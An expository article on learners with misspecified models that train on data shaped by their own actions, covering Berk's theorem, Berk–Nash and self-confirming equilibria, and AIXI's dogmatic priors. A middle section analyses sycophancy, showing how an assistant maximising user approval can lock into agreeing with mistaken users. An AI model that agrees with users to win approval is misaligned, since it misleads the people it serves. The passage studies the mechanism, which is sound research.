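# Self-confirming misspecified models: learners trained on data from their own outputs

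## Learning from fixed data, and what changes when the learner produces the data

A self-confirming misspecified model is a wrong model of the world that keeps producing evidence for itself, because the learner acts on it and then learns from the results. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, describe a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can tell which customers will tip generously, and gives them better service. If better service raises tips, they do tip more, which seems to confirm that he can predict tips even if he can't, and a longer record of the same kind would only make him more confident.

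In the 1960s, statisticians worked out what a learner with a wrong model comes to believe when its actions don't affect the data. The waiter's case is harder, but its analysis builds on their work.

### Model classes and misfit

A learner in this theory considers only a *model class*, a set of models indexed by a parameter, each of which assigns probabilities to whatever the learner might observe. For a coin, the parameter could be the chance of heads and the class a short list of permitted chances. A learner is *misspecified* when the process that generates the data is not in its class. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, collect cases from economics, among them a firm that estimates demand for its product but leaves out its competitors' prices, and a taxpayer who faces a rising marginal rate but behaves as if the rate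 were constant. The mathematics is the same whether the cause is a bias that the learner does not recognise or a deliberate simplification of something too complicated to represent.

A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, a set of weights on the models in its class that add up to one. After each observation, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the observation, then rescales the weights to add up to one again. The new weights are the posterior. A model outside the class has no weight to multiply, so no amount of data can bring it in. Because the weights always add up to one, the posterior compares the models only with each other. A learner can therefore become almost certain of a model that describes the data badly if every other model in the class is worse.

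To measure how badly, statisticians use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a true distribution P and a model M over possible outcomes y, it is

KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(y) · log [ P(y) / M(y) ].

To compute the KL divergence, we divide each outcome's true probability by the probability the model gives it, take the logarithm, and average the results, weighting each outcome by how often it really occurs. This is how much higher the log-likelihood per observation is, on average, under the truth than under the model. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. A *best-fitting model* is a member of the class with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, and there may be more than one.

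KL divergence is not an ordinary distance, and the parameter numerically closest to the truth may not give the best fit. A model fits very badly when it gives very little probability to things that do happen. In a constructed example, a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, and the learner can only believe that this probability is 0.8 or 0.99. Although 0.99 is slightly closer to 0.9, its KL divergence is about 0.144, compared with 0.037 for 0.8, because it gives tails a probability of only 0.01 when tails actually comes up one time in ten.

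### Where belief goes when the source is fixed

*Fixed data* are data whose distribution does not depend on what the learner does; economists call them exogenous. In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) studied what happens to a Bayesian posterior when the data are fixed and the learner's model class may not contain their source. He proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of parameter values. For independent draws from one source, that set consists of the best-fitting models in the class, even if the true model is not among them.

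Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give a version of the theorem that includes a rate of convergence. For any closed set of models that excludes all the best-fitting ones, let ρ be the gap between the smallest KL divergence in the set and the smallest in the whole class. After t observations, the learner's total belief in the set is at most a constant times e^(−ρt), apart from an error in the rate that vanishes as the data accumulate. Belief in the worse-fitting models therefore decays exponentially, and it decays faster the worse they fit.

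The proof has three steps:

1. The log-likelihood of a model is a sum with one term for each observation. By the law of large numbers, the average of those terms settles at its expected value, so a model falls behind the truth by its own KL divergence on each observation. Continuity and a bound on the likelihood ratios make this hold across the whole class at once.
2. Every model in the chosen set fits worse than the best model by at least ρ. The set's combined likelihood, relative to the best model's, therefore shrinks roughly like e^(−ρt).
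3. The prior puts some weight on models very close to the best fit, and their likelihood barely shrinks relative to the best. When the learner rescales, those models absorb nearly all of the belief.

The prior affects how quickly the posterior concentrates, but not where, as long as it gives some weight to every neighbourhood of the best fit. This condition is easy to meet with finitely many parameters. In infinite-dimensional classes it can fail even for priors that seem to spread their weight widely, as Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1986. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the concentration result to such classes, with an explicit condition on the prior's weight.

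On independent draws from a fixed source, maximum likelihood, the method that picks the parameter under which the observed data were most probable, approaches the same wrong model as Bayesian learning. White (1982) derived this target for maximum likelihood in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*. Lecture notes from Stanford explain that a model's expected log-likelihood equals a quantity that depends only on the truth, minus the model's KL divergence, so maximizing the expected log-likelihood minimizes the divergence.

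### Two coins

Esponda and Pouzo illustrate the theorem with a fair coin. Suppose the learner considers only 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as possible chances of heads, so the true value, 0.5, is excluded. With natural logarithms, the KL divergences are about 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511 respectively. Belief settles on 0.6 because its divergence is the smallest.

A constructed example shows the speed. If 100 tosses yield exactly 50 heads, the data favour 0.6 over 0.3, its nearest rival, by about 790 to 1. After 200 tosses with 100 heads, the ratio is about 630,000 to 1. Short runs can mislead. For example, 40 heads in 100 tosses would favour 0.3 by roughly 350 to 1. But a share of heads that far from a half becomes rarer as the number of tosses grows, so the learner eventually becomes nearly certain that a fair coin favours heads.

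Suppose the list holds only 0.25 and 0.75. These fit a fair coin equally badly, and the posterior never converges, a result already in Berk's paper. Each tail multiplies the odds in favour of 0.25 by three and each head divides them by three, so the odds depend only on the prior and on how many more tails than heads have turned up. With a fair coin, that surplus is a random walk without drift, which rises above every level and falls below every level infinitely often. The posterior therefore keeps swinging between near-certainty in 0.25 and near-certainty in 0.75.

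The learner in this second example is seldom in doubt, though. If it starts with equal weights on its two models, a surplus of only five tails gives odds of 243 to 1 for one over the other, and after 10,000 tosses the typical surplus of heads or tails is about 100. At most late dates, therefore, the learner is almost certain of one of its two wrong models, and it will later be just as certain of the other. Under misspecification, a confident belief need not be stable, so an observer who checked this learner only once could not tell that its belief would change.

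Another kind of tie arises when several parameter values describe exactly the same distribution, so no data from that source could separate them. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, studies this case for a continuum of parameters. In his example, two explanations fit a worker's stalled career perfectly. Either she has no ability, in which case her circumstances make no difference, or she has some ability and her circumstances exactly cancel it. The first explanation needs one parameter to take a precise value and the second needs two, so far more of the parameter space lies close to the first, and her belief concentrates there as data accumulate. Jin's result sharpens Berk's theorem where the best fits make identical predictions, but it does not settle the case of the coin with two permitted values, where the tied models predict different things.

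### Why a familiar convergence proof does not help

The swinging coin may surprise readers who know Bayesian learning, because a theorem appears to rule it out. From the learner's own point of view, its belief today is its best forecast of its belief tomorrow. If it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it should be more confident already. A sequence with this property is a martingale, and Doob's theorem shows that a bounded martingale converges with probability one. Beliefs lie between zero and one, so they should converge.

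In the martingale theorem, "with probability one" refers to the learner's own probability, a mixture of the models in its class weighted by its prior. A misspecified learner's mixture does not include the true process, so the theorem's guarantee need not hold under that process. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give this as their reason for building on Berk's line of work instead of the martingale theorem.

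The coin with two permitted values shows how the martingale property can fail. Suppose the learner has reached a belief of 0.9 in the model with a 0.25 chance of heads, so it expects heads with probability 0.3. A head would cut its belief to 0.75 and a tail would raise it to about 0.964. Weighted by the learner's own odds, these average to 0.9, as the martingale property requires. But the coin is fair, and at the true odds the average is about 0.857.

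The learner is certain that the share of heads will approach either a quarter or three quarters. The share actually approaches a half, an event to which the learner gives probability zero, so Doob's theorem guarantees nothing for this misspecified learner. Even when the learner is correctly specified, the theorem covers almost every parameter value under the prior, but not necessarily the true one.

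### When the data depend on what the learner does

Berk's and White's theorems both assume that the data come from a single distribution, and "best-fitting" means closest to that distribution. The waiter's data have no such distribution, because the tips he observes depend on how he serves. Data whose distribution depends on the learner's actions or outputs are *own-output data*; economists call them endogenous.

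A learner's actions can shape its data in two ways. They can change the outcomes themselves, as good service changes tips. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before its symptoms were plain. He made his diagnoses by feeling patients' tongues, and he was spreading the disease with his hands. Actions can also determine which outcomes the learner sees. An employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed, so its evidence about a hiring test comes only from people the test favoured.

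A model's misfit has to be measured separately for each action. Esponda and Pouzo use the KL divergence between the truth and the model under each action, then average these divergences, weighting each by how often the learner takes that action. The best-fitting model minimises this average, so it can change when the action frequencies change, even if the outside world stays the same.

Which model in the waiter's class is closest to the truth depends on how he behaves, as some constructed numbers show. Suppose that all diners are alike, and leave a generous tip with probability 0.7 after good service and 0.3 after poor service. The waiter's models allow one probability of a generous tip for diners in suits and another for diners in casual clothes, but give service no role. If he serves diners in suits well and everyone else poorly, the best-fitting model has 0.7 for suits and 0.3 for casual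 clothes. If he reverses his habits, the two figures swap. If he serves everybody well, both are 0.7, and if he gives diners in suits good service only half the time, their figure is 0.5.

Under the first habit, his model also correctly predicts the tips he collects. He could check it against his takings every night and find no discrepancy, but he would still be wrong about what would happen if he served a casually dressed table well.

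The learner's target moves with its behaviour only when the model class is misspecified and the data come from the learner's own outputs. If the class contains the true process, that process fits perfectly whatever the learner does, so it is always among the best-fitting models. Other models may tie with it because the data contain no evidence about untried actions. If the class is misspecified but the data are fixed, the target is wrong but does not change.

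A modified form of Berk's theorem still holds. Esponda and colleagues show that, late in the process, belief roughly concentrates on the models that best fit the data given the frequencies of all the actions taken so far, so a single recent action has little effect. But those frequencies depend on the learner's earlier beliefs, which led to its actions. Each action determines the distribution of the next observation, and the learner refits its models to a record that includes that observation before acting again. Esponda and Pouzo note that the analysis does not require the learner to choose its actions optimally, so it also covers a habit like the waiter's. The loop may settle at what they call a Berk–Nash equilibrium, where belief and behaviour sustain each other, or it may never settle.

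## When the best-fitting model confirms itself

The waiter serves his customers out of habit, but most of the theory is about a learner that takes whichever action looks best under its current belief. Its behaviour therefore changes when its belief does. For such a learner, a Berk–Nash equilibrium has an exact definition.

### One learner and its data

The learner faces the same decision in every round. It takes an action a, observes a consequence y, and receives a payoff that depends on both. For example, an assistant that answers questions might choose between two kinds of answer, see whether the user approves, and receive a payoff of one for approval and zero otherwise.

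When the learner takes action a, the true process generates consequence y with probability P(y | a), which the learner doesn't know. Each model in the learner's class, with parameter θ, gives its own probability M_θ(y | a) for every action, including those the learner has never taken. So when the learner picks a model to fit the data from actions it has tried, it also adopts that model's predictions about the others.

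Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, call a model class misspecified if no single parameter value gives the true probabilities for all actions. A class can therefore be misspecified even if, for each action, some parameter value gives that action's true probabilities.

If σ(a) is the share of rounds in which the learner takes action a, the average misfit introduced earlier is

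K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(a) · KL( P(· | a) ‖ M_θ(· | a) ),

where the sum runs over the actions. If the learner never takes an action, its share is zero and it drops out of the sum, so a model can be badly wrong about that action without fitting any worse. Esponda and Pouzo prove that the average misfit is zero exactly when the model gives the true probabilities for every action the learner does take.

In this set-up, only the learner's belief carries over from one round to the next. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (2026) applies the equilibrium idea to Markov decision processes, where actions also change the state the learner faces in the next round. Methods for computing equilibria in these processes are still largely undeveloped. The simpler set-up is enough to show how a wrong model can sustain itself.

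### The two conditions for equilibrium

A set of action shares σ is a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if there is a belief, meaning a set of weights on the models in the class, that satisfies two conditions:

1. **Optimal action.** Every action with a positive share has the highest expected payoff under that belief.
2. **Best-fitting belief.** The belief gives weight only to models that minimise the average misfit K(σ, θ), with the misfit averaged over those same shares.

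To check whether a habit is an equilibrium, we suppose that the learner has followed it for a long time and find the models that best fit the resulting data. Then we ask whether some way of dividing belief among those models would make the habit optimal. If so, the habit is an equilibrium, and more data of the same kind will give the learner no reason to stop.

As with fixed data, the best-fitting model may still predict the observed data badly. The second condition restricts beliefs about untried actions only through the model class. If the class links the actions, as in the example below, it can restrict those beliefs very tightly.

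Economists look for these states because of two results by Esponda and Pouzo. Under mild conditions, if a learner settles on a single action, that action must be a Berk–Nash equilibrium. If there are finitely many actions and consequences, at least one equilibrium exists, although it may require the learner to use more than one action. Neither result guarantees that the learner's behaviour will settle.

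### An assistant that learns what earns approval

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this framework to explain sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users who are wrong. In the paper's example, an assistant can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them. The user, or a model trained to imitate users' judgements, then approves or doesn't. The true chance of approval is pS after agreeing and pH after correcting. The assistant's payoff is approval, so it has no separate preference for honesty.

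The assistant's model class has one parameter, t. In each model, users approve with probability t if the assistant agrees with them and 1 − t if it corrects them, so agreeing looks better whenever t is above one half. The class can represent users who reward agreement or users who reward correction, but not users who usually like both or usually dislike both.

To find the best-fitting t, notice that approval after agreeing and disapproval after correcting both have probability t under the model. The assistant treats them as the same kind of evidence. In effect it is tossing a coin, where "heads" means either of these two outcomes and t is the chance of heads. The best-fitting value is simply how often heads really comes up:

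t = (share agreeing) × pS + (share correcting) × (1 − pH).

We can check this by calculus. If m is the true frequency of heads, the part of the average misfit that depends on t is −m log t − (1 − m) log(1 − t). Its derivative is zero only at t = m, which is the minimum.

If x is the share of rounds in which the assistant agrees, the formula becomes

t = (1 − pH) + x · (pS + pH − 1).

The last bracket shows how behaviour feeds back into belief. Agreeing more often raises t and makes agreeing look better when pS + pH is above one, and does the opposite when the sum is below one.

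When the sum is one, the bracket is zero and behaviour has no effect on the best fit. The one-parameter model is then correct, since t = pS also gives 1 − t = pH. If the true chances were 0.3 and 0.7, for instance, the assistant would arrive at t = 0.3 whatever it did, so it could learn that corrections earn approval 70% of the time without ever making one.

When pS + pH is not 1, the class is misspecified, but only when we consider both actions together. The assistant can fit agreeing perfectly with t = pS and correcting perfectly with t = 1 − pH, but no single t fits both perfectly. Xu and colleagues offer a practical test for misspecification, which is whether some action has a positive misfit even under the model that fits it best. That test would miss their own example, so the example needs the joint definition that Dai and colleagues use.

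### Two sets of approval rates

The table works through two cases. In both, correcting the user really does earn more approval than agreeing.

| True chances | Assistant's habit | Best-fitting t (expected approval for agreeing) | 1 − t (expected approval for correcting) | What now looks best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pS = 0.7, pH = 0.8 | Always agree | 0.7 | 0.3 | Agree |
| pS = 0.7, pH = 0.8 | Always correct | 0.2 | 0.8 | Correct |
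| pS = 0.7, pH = 0.8 | Agree 60% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| pS = 0.3, pH = 0.4 | Always agree | 0.3 | 0.7 | Correct |
| pS = 0.3, pH = 0.4 | Always correct | 0.6 | 0.4 | Agree |
| pS = 0.3, pH = 0.4 | Agree one time in three | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |

Suppose first that users are easy to please, with pS = 0.7 and pH = 0.8. An assistant that always agrees gets approval 70% of the time, concludes that t = 0.7, and expects only 30% approval if it corrects anyone, so it keeps agreeing. An assistant that always corrects the same users gets approval 80% of the time, concludes that t = 0.2, and keeps correcting. Two copies of the same assistant with different early habits could therefore end up with opposite beliefs about what users want, even though each correctly predicts its own approval rate.

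In another equilibrium, the assistant agrees 60% of the time, because that rate makes the two actions look equally good. This equilibrium is fragile because agreeing slightly more often raises t above one half and makes agreeing look strictly better, while agreeing slightly less often makes correcting look strictly better.

Now suppose that users are hard to please, with pS = 0.3 and pH = 0.4. Each pure habit, meaning a habit of taking only one action, then produces evidence against itself. An assistant that always agrees gets mostly disapproval. Because it can't conclude that users dislike both agreement and correction, it infers that they want corrections and predicts 70% approval for correcting. When it switches to correcting, it gets only 40% approval and infers that users prefer agreement after all.

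In the only equilibrium of this second case, the assistant agrees one third of the time, because t = 0.6 − 0.3x equals one half only when x = 1/3. Xu and colleagues list the case as having no equilibrium because their definition includes only equilibria in which the assistant always takes the same action. The original definition also allows mixtures of actions, so the case is consistent with the theorem that an equilibrium exists.

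Esponda and Pouzo explain that an equilibrium with several actions can describe how often the learner takes each one over the long run, so the assistant doesn't have to choose at random. Here, it prefers agreeing when it has agreed in less than a third of rounds and correcting when it has agreed in more than a third. It could switch between the two indefinitely while having a definite preference at almost every moment. Or small random influences on the payoffs could decide its choice when the two actions look nearly equal.

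Dai and colleagues find a similar division for a learner that has only two models, each of which recommends a different action. If each model fits better than the other on data from the action it recommends, the situation is self-confirming. In their example, a firm keeps one pricing rule for good, possibly the wrong one, because sales at that price support the demand model behind it. If each model fits worse than the other on data from its own recommended action, the situation is self-defeating, and the firm keeps moving between prices even though demand never changes. If one model fits better under both actions, the learner can settle on it whatever it does.

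### Where the threshold of one half comes from

The best-fitting t always lies between 1 − pH, its value when the assistant always corrects, and pS, its value when the assistant always agrees. What matters is which side of one half these two values fall on. Xu and colleagues work out the consequences:

- If pS is above one half and pH is below it, always agreeing is the only equilibrium.
- If pH is above one half and pS is below it, always correcting is the only equilibrium.
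- If both are above one half, always agreeing and always correcting are both equilibria.
- If both are below one half, neither pure habit is an equilibrium.

Users therefore rule out agreement as a lasting habit in this model only if they approve of corrections more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. Approving of corrections more often than agreement is not enough, because the assistant's own model leads it to compare each approval rate with one half instead of with the other rate.

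But this threshold depends on the model class and is not a general fact about approval. In a constructed variant, suppose the assistant assumes that the two chances add up to 1.5 instead of 1. It would then prefer agreeing only when t is above 0.75. If the true chances were 0.7 and 0.8, this assumption would be correct, and the assistant would learn to correct users whichever habit it started with. The trap comes from a false assumption that ties the two actions together.

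A class can also be misspecified without causing trouble. If pS is 0.3 and pH is 0.75, they sum to 1.05, so no value of t gives the correct chance of approval for both actions. But the best fit stays between 0.25 and 0.3 whatever the assistant does, so it always chooses to correct. When an assistant is stuck agreeing although corrections would earn more, it loses less approval per round than the amount by which pS + pH exceeds one. For example, if pS is 0.7 and pH is 0.8, it loses 0.1 per round, and the sum exceeds one by 0.5.

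### How evidence about one action misleads about the other

Like the waiter, the assistant that always agrees with easily pleased users predicts its own results correctly, so its average misfit is zero. Its mistake is about corrections, which it has never tried. Whenever a user approves of an agreeable answer, the assistant raises its estimate of t, and under its model class this also lowers its estimate of how well a correction would do. The approval is sound evidence about agreeing but not about correcting, since users who like being agreed with may like being corrected even more.

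The assistant that always corrects makes the same mistake in the other direction. Its model predicts that users will approve of agreement only 20% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. This error does no harm, because correcting is the better choice anyway. A good choice in equilibrium therefore doesn't show that the learner has a good model.

When users are hard to please, the model wrongly predicts what the assistant observes. At the equilibrium, the assistant expects approval half the time from either action, but it gets it 30% of the time when it agrees and 40% when it corrects, or about 37% overall. The belief still meets the equilibrium condition because no other value of t fits better. An assistant that checked how well its best model fits the data, instead of only comparing models with each other, could in principle discover that something was wrong. The same check would find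 nothing when users are easily pleased and the assistant always agrees.

Whether a wrong model does any damage depends on what it gets wrong. Esponda and Pouzo show this with the taxpayer who believes that the marginal rate is constant when it really rises with income. If she thinks her tax is a fixed percentage of her income, the best-fitting percentage is the average rate she pays. This is lower than the rate on an extra unit of income, so she works more than she would if she understood the schedule. If her model also allows a fixed amount, positive or negative, to be added, then under Esponda and Pouzo's assumptions the best-fitting line has the right slope at the income she chooses. She is still wrong that the rate is constant, but she works exactly the right amount. The extra parameter lets her estimate the marginal rate, which her decision depends on, separately from the average rate.

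### A learner with two free parameters

We can likewise give the assistant one parameter, u, for the chance of approval after agreeing and another, v, for the chance after correcting. The class now contains every possible pair of approval rates, so it is correctly specified. If the assistant always agrees with easily pleased users, the best-fitting models are those with u = 0.7 and any value of v. Its data contain no information about corrections, so its belief about v does not change.

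Suppose both assistants start by treating all parameter values as equally likely, agree 100 times, and receive 70 approvals. The one-parameter assistant now estimates that corrections would earn approval about 30% of the time, with a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points. The true figure of 80% is about eleven standard deviations away. The two-parameter assistant still treats all values of v as equally likely, so its average estimate for corrections is 50%.

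Even so, the two-parameter assistant may keep agreeing. It predicts 70% approval from agreeing and 50% from correcting, so it has no reason to switch if it maximizes only the current round's approval. Agreeing meets both conditions for a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo prove that a correctly specified learner in such an equilibrium can be wrong only about actions it doesn't take. Economists call this state a self-confirming equilibrium.

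So a correct model class doesn't guarantee the better action. Xu and colleagues compare their misspecified assistant with one that has no misspecification, and find that the correctly specified assistant always chooses whichever action earns more approval. But in their proof, they assume that this assistant's beliefs about both actions are correct. For that, the assistant needs evidence about both actions as well as a model class that can represent the truth.

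The second parameter does change how the assistant responds to such evidence. If the two-parameter assistant keeps correcting users in some fixed share of rounds, however small, its estimate of v will approach 0.8 and agreeing will stop looking best. The one-parameter assistant would still prefer agreeing if it corrected users in, say, 30% of rounds. A two-parameter assistant that keeps using both actions learns both approval rates, so it can't remain in an equilibrium that mixes the two actions unless their approval rates are equal.

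With hard-to-please users, the second parameter also stops the assistant from switching back and forth, because disapproval of one action no longer counts in favour of the other. If the assistant tries both often enough, it learns that users approve of agreement 30% of the time and of corrections 40% of the time, and it settles on correcting. It could also stay with agreeing, but only if it expected users to approve of corrections no more than 30% of the time.

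The one-parameter class has an advantage when the link it assumes is true. If the real chances are 0.3 and 0.7, an assistant that always agrees will learn from its failures that it should correct users. With two parameters, it would have to make some corrections to find that out. A learner with many possible actions can't try them all, so it has to draw conclusions about some from others, which requires assumptions that its data may never test.

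## How the equilibrium concepts differ

Economists have several equilibrium concepts for learners whose behavior has stabilized, and each concept permits different mistakes. For example, an assistant that always agrees with users can be wrong about the effects of correcting them, either because its model class links its predictions about agreeing and correcting, or because it has never corrected anyone.

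### What beliefs must get right

The equilibrium concepts differ in whether a learner's beliefs must be right about what it observes, and in whether they must be right about what it would observe if it acted differently.

*Nash equilibrium*, the standard concept in game theory, requires each player to choose a best strategy given what the others do, and to correctly predict the consequences of every available action, including those it never takes. For a single learner with no opponents, this means choosing the action that is actually best.

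*Self-confirming equilibrium*, which Fudenberg and Levine developed for games in 1993, requires only that beliefs be right about what players observe. Esponda and Pouzo connect it to the economist Frank Hahn's 1973 view that an economy is in equilibrium when new data no longer lead people to revise their theories.

Berk–Nash equilibrium requires neither. Beliefs only have to fit the observed data as well as the model class allows.

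| Concept | Beliefs about what the learner observes | Beliefs about what it does not observe | When a Berk–Nash equilibrium is of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Correct | Correct | The class contains the truth, and all best-fitting models agree about every action |
| Self-confirming | Correct | May be wrong | The class contains the truth |
| Berk–Nash | Best fit in the class, possibly wrong | Limited only by the class | Always |

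If a learner's model class contains the truth, the true model is among the best-fitting ones. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the learner can then be wrong only about actions it doesn't take, so the equilibrium is self-confirming. If the best-fitting models also agree about every action, they must all be right, and the equilibrium is Nash.

In the other direction, Esponda and Pouzo prove that every Nash equilibrium is a Berk–Nash equilibrium when the model class contains the truth. A self-confirming equilibrium may not be a Berk–Nash equilibrium even then, because the class can still exclude the false belief that supports it. Suppose users approve of agreement 30% of the time and of corrections 70% of the time. An assistant that always agrees, and believes that corrections would earn only 10% approval, is in a self-confirming equilibrium. But the one-parameter assistant described earlier can't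 hold that belief, because once it has learned that agreement earns 30% approval, its model class implies 70% approval for corrections.

### Ignorance with a correct model class

Fudenberg (2024) gives a small example of a learner whose only problem is missing evidence. The learner can stay out of a gamble and receive nothing, or go in and either win 1 or lose 1. It considers two possible chances of winning, 0.1 and 0.6, and the true chance is 0.6. If it initially gives 0.1 a 90% probability, it expects to lose about 0.7 by going in, so it stays out. Staying out produces no evidence about the gamble, so the learner keeps forgoing an average gain of 0.2 per round.

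This learner might do better if it cared about the future, since a few losses would be a small price for discovering a good gamble. But foresight isn't always enough. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, plans ahead to maximise its total discounted reward. Its model class contains every computable environment, so it is correctly specified in any computable world. Yet Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a bad prior can make it follow almost any policy indefinitely. They call this a "dogmatic prior", and they construct it as follows:

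1. Choose any computable policy, however foolish, and an ordinary prior for AIXI. Then define a "hell" environment. While the agent follows the policy, hell produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that the ordinary prior gives them. After any departure, it gives zero reward forever.
2. Choose a small number ε, and build a new prior that gives hell a share 1/(1 + ε) of the belief and the ordinary prior the remaining ε/(1 + ε).
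3. While the agent follows the policy, both parts of this prior give the same probability to everything it sees. Its belief in hell therefore never changes.
4. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is a weighted average of future rewards, so departing is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). If the agent expects more than ε from following the policy, it never departs.

With ε = 0.05, for example, the agent is about 95% sure that departing leads to hell, and values any departure at less than 0.048. It will stay with a policy that it expects to earn 0.06, even if another would earn 0.9. As in a self-confirming equilibrium, AIXI learns to predict the value of its own behaviour but not, in general, the value of actions it doesn't take.

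*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gets the result without needing an environment in the model class that, like Hell, imitates the agent's whole prior. It gives each environment a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows the policy but punishes any departure, and it puts much more weight on the twin. The usual remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random from its posterior and acts as if it were the true one.

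### Misspecification with plenty of evidence

A misspecified learner can stay wrong even when it sees everything. In another of Fudenberg's examples, an object is worth 1, 2 or 3 to its seller, with equal probability, and 2.5 more to the buyer. The buyer names a price without knowing the object's value, and the seller accepts any price that is at least its value to her. Afterwards, the buyer learns the object's value, whether or not he bought it.

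The buyer learns the correct average value of the objects and how often sellers would accept each price. But his model class treats an object's value as independent of whether its seller accepts, so he can't learn that a higher price attracts better objects. The table compares his estimates with the truth. Its last column shows a constructed variant in which he sees only the objects he buys and has been offering a price of 2.

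| Price | True average profit | Estimate if he sees every object | Estimate if he sees only his purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The best price is 3, which is the Nash equilibrium, but the buyer offers 2 in both versions. If he sees every object, he expects to gain 2.5 from each purchase but gains 2, so his own results contradict his model. If he sees only his purchases, he correctly forecasts his gain at a price of 2 and is wrong only about other prices. The extra data make his forecast of his own results worse because he also fits his model to objects he could never have bought.

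Trying other prices wouldn't help this buyer. He would prefer a price of 3 to 2 only if he believed that the average object was worth more than 5 to him, but whatever mixture of prices he tries, the average he sees will be between 3.5 and 4.5. By contrast, the learner who stays out of a good gamble would discover its mistake if it took the gamble often enough.

Economists had already studied such buyers using *cursed equilibrium*, named after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where bidders overlook that winning suggests others thought the object was worth less. That concept includes the mistaken belief in its definition. Esponda and Pouzo instead derive the belief from a learner who assumes independence and fits the data, which makes cursed equilibrium another special case of Berk–Nash equilibrium.

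### When several wrong models fit equally well

The basic definition has a problem when more than one model fits best. Fudenberg describes an urn with four white balls, one red and one blue. A learner repeatedly sees the colour of a ball drawn from it, but is certain that no more than three of the six balls share a colour. The two best-fitting models both have three white balls, but one has two red and one blue, while the other has one red and two blue.

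We can see why this matters for behaviour by adding our own bets to the example. In each round, the learner can bet on red, bet on blue, or take a safe payment of 0.3. A winning bet pays 1. If the learner is sure of the model with more red, it thinks red has a one in three chance and bets on red. If it is sure of the model with more blue, it bets on blue. If it gives the models equal weight, it thinks each colour has a one in four chance and takes the safe payment. All three actions are therefore Berk–Nash equilibria, although the safe payment is the best choice because each colour actually comes up only one time in six.

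Each red ball doubles the odds in favour of the model with more red, and each blue ball halves them. The learner's belief swings back and forth, like that of the learner with two permitted coins, and spends almost all its time near one extreme or the other. The learner takes the safe payment only while the counts of red and blue are nearly equal. The share of rounds in which this happens shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the learner almost always bets on one of the two colours.

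No single belief makes both bets optimal, because any belief under which they look equally good makes the safe payment look better. So a mixture of red and blue bets isn't a Berk–Nash equilibrium, even though it describes what the learner does. A *generalised Berk–Nash equilibrium* allows a different belief to support each action, as long as each belief is confined to the best-fitting models given the overall action shares. Esponda and Pouzo report that if a learner's action shares converge, the limit is a generalised equilibrium with probability one. If the best-fitting models also make identical predictions about the actions in use, the limit is an ordinary Berk–Nash equilibrium. Neither result guarantees that the shares converge, and in the urn example they don't, because the learner alternates between ever longer runs of each bet.

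Single actions also need a stricter test when several models tie for best fit. An action is a *uniform Berk–Nash equilibrium* if, for every best-fitting model, the action is optimal under some belief that includes only models making the same predictions as that one about the action. These models may differ about other actions, so the definition still allows the learner to be ignorant about them.

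Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack proved in 2021 that if a learner has any chance of settling permanently on an action, that action must be a uniform equilibrium. As Fudenberg explains, random fluctuations in the data favour each tied model infinitely often, strongly enough to concentrate belief on it, so the learner will eventually abandon an action that is bad under any one of them. The result holds both for patient learners and for those that care only about the current round.

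Because its definition is stricter, a uniform equilibrium may not exist, unlike an ordinary Berk–Nash equilibrium. Showing that none exists proves that behaviour won't converge. In the urn example, none of the three actions is a uniform equilibrium, so the learner can never settle on one. If the safe payment were 0.4, taking it would be the best choice under both models, and the learner would eventually stick to it.

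### Bounds on behaviour that may never settle

The guarantees so far apply only if something converges. *Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) gives one that doesn't need this condition. Its procedure starts with all the available actions and keeps each one only if some mixture of them would produce data whose best-fitting models could make that action optimal. It then repeats the test using only mixtures of the remaining actions, since the deleted actions can no longer supply the data, and continues until no more are deleted. The actions that remain are the *Berk–Nash rationalizable* actions. With probability one, every action that the learner takes infinitely often is among them.

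The buyer's problem needs only one round of deletion. No mixture of prices can make offering 1 or 3 look best to him, so he eventually offers 2 every time.

Other problems need many rounds. Esponda and Pouzo use an example in which a worker's average output is (ability + effort) × θ, where θ is an unknown return she has to learn. She is certain that her ability is higher than it is. In a constructed version, her true ability is 1, she believes it is 2, and the true return is 1. She can choose any effort a from 0 to 1 at a cost of a²/2, so her best effort equals her estimate of θ.

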